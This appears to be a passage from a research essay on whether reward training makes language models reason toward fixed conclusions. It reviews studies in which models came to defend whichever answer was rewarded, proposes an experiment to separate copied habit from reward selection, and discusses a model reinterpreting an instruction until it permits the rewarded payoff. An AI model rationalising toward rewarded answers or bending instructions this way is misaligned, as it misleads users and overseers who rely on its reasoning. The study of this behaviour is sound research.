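| Justifying chains at the start | After rewarding one fixed conclusion | After rewarding right answers to hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.02% |
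| 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model's initial tendency to produce justifications comes from what it copied, and the reward then strengthens or weakens that tendency. If the model never produces justifications, the reward cannot make them more common.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, found this pattern with a different habit, arguing with oneself. They first trained some small models on examples written as conversations and others on examples written as monologues, then rewarded them for solving number puzzles. The models trained on conversations improved faster, especially early on. Conversational habits also grew in models given neither kind of example, but these had presumably read much human conversation in their original training.

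The evidence on justification is harder to interpret. Howe and Carroll started each run with the same model, and it came to defend whichever choice they had rewarded. Copying alone can't explain why its arguments changed with the reward. But the reward may have changed only the model's answers, and the model may have defended them out of copied habit, as Chua's models may have done.

An experiment could separate the two explanations:

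1. Train one copy of a small model on examples that start from a conclusion and defend it, and another on examples that work towards one. Keep the topics and lengths the same.
2. Divide each copy into further copies, and reward half of them for one fixed conclusion and half for its opposite.
3. Within each of these groups, let half the copies write a chain of thought during the rewarded training, and have the other half give only answers.
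4. Let every copy write chains on new questions, and have people who don't know its history count the justifications.

If models merely copy justification, the count should depend on the examples in step 1, and it should be just as high in copies that wrote no chains while earning rewards. If rewards select for justification, the copies that wrote chains should justify more, even if they started with few examples. The copies that gave only answers must choose the rewarded conclusion as often as the copies that wrote chains, because otherwise they would have less to justify.

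Even a clear result for selection would not test the effect of a listener. Researchers could test that by repeating the experiment with a judge who reads the chain and can reject the answer because of it. Under Mercier and Sperber's theory, we would expect the arguments to become more convincing to that judge, not just more frequent.

### Whether "motivated" needs a motive

Howe and Carroll borrow the term "motivated reasoning" from Kunda and apply it when a reasoner "has a desired outcome in mind". This sounds as if the model must want something, and when the term is applied to people, it usually does mean that they want something. Someone watching a test strip for signs of illness hopes to be well, and we have much more evidence of this than how they argue about the strip, since they also visit doctors and worry about symptoms.

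One argument for calling models' reasoning "motivated" is that psychologists don't observe people's wishes directly either. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong inferred a motive from shifts in people's self-descriptions, and Howe and Carroll saw models' arguments shift with the reward. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* goes further and calls language models sophists, after Plato's description of speakers who produce belief without knowledge, though it explicitly uses the word to describe a function, not a character.

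Musi and colleagues object to treating models as if they were people in an argument. They say that if models construct meaning at all, they do it in a fundamentally different way, and that the "thinking" of reasoning models differs significantly from ours. For example, developers can set a model's "effort" by changing how much text it may write. They acknowledge that it is controversial whether models understand anything. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* raises a related doubt about knowledge. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that knowledge comes from intellectual virtues, including a desire for contact with reality. A model paired with a proof checker has no such desire, so on her account its proofs would not count as knowledge, however reliable they were.

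Much of this disagreement goes away if "motivated" reasoning means only that the conclusion determines which reasons the reasoner accepts. A model could reason this way without wanting or feeling anything, so "conclusion-driven" would be a less misleading term.

Even this weaker claim needs evidence. A model trained to prefer immediate payoffs may have learned to give the future little weight and may reason straightforwardly from that preference, just as an impatient person who takes a smaller payment now isn't necessarily rationalising. But if the model is told to favour long-term benefit and reinterprets that instruction until it permits the immediate payoff, impatience alone doesn't explain its reasoning. It is misreading the instruction in a way that favours the rewarded answer, which is the best reason for comparing it with a person who argues towards a conclusion they want.
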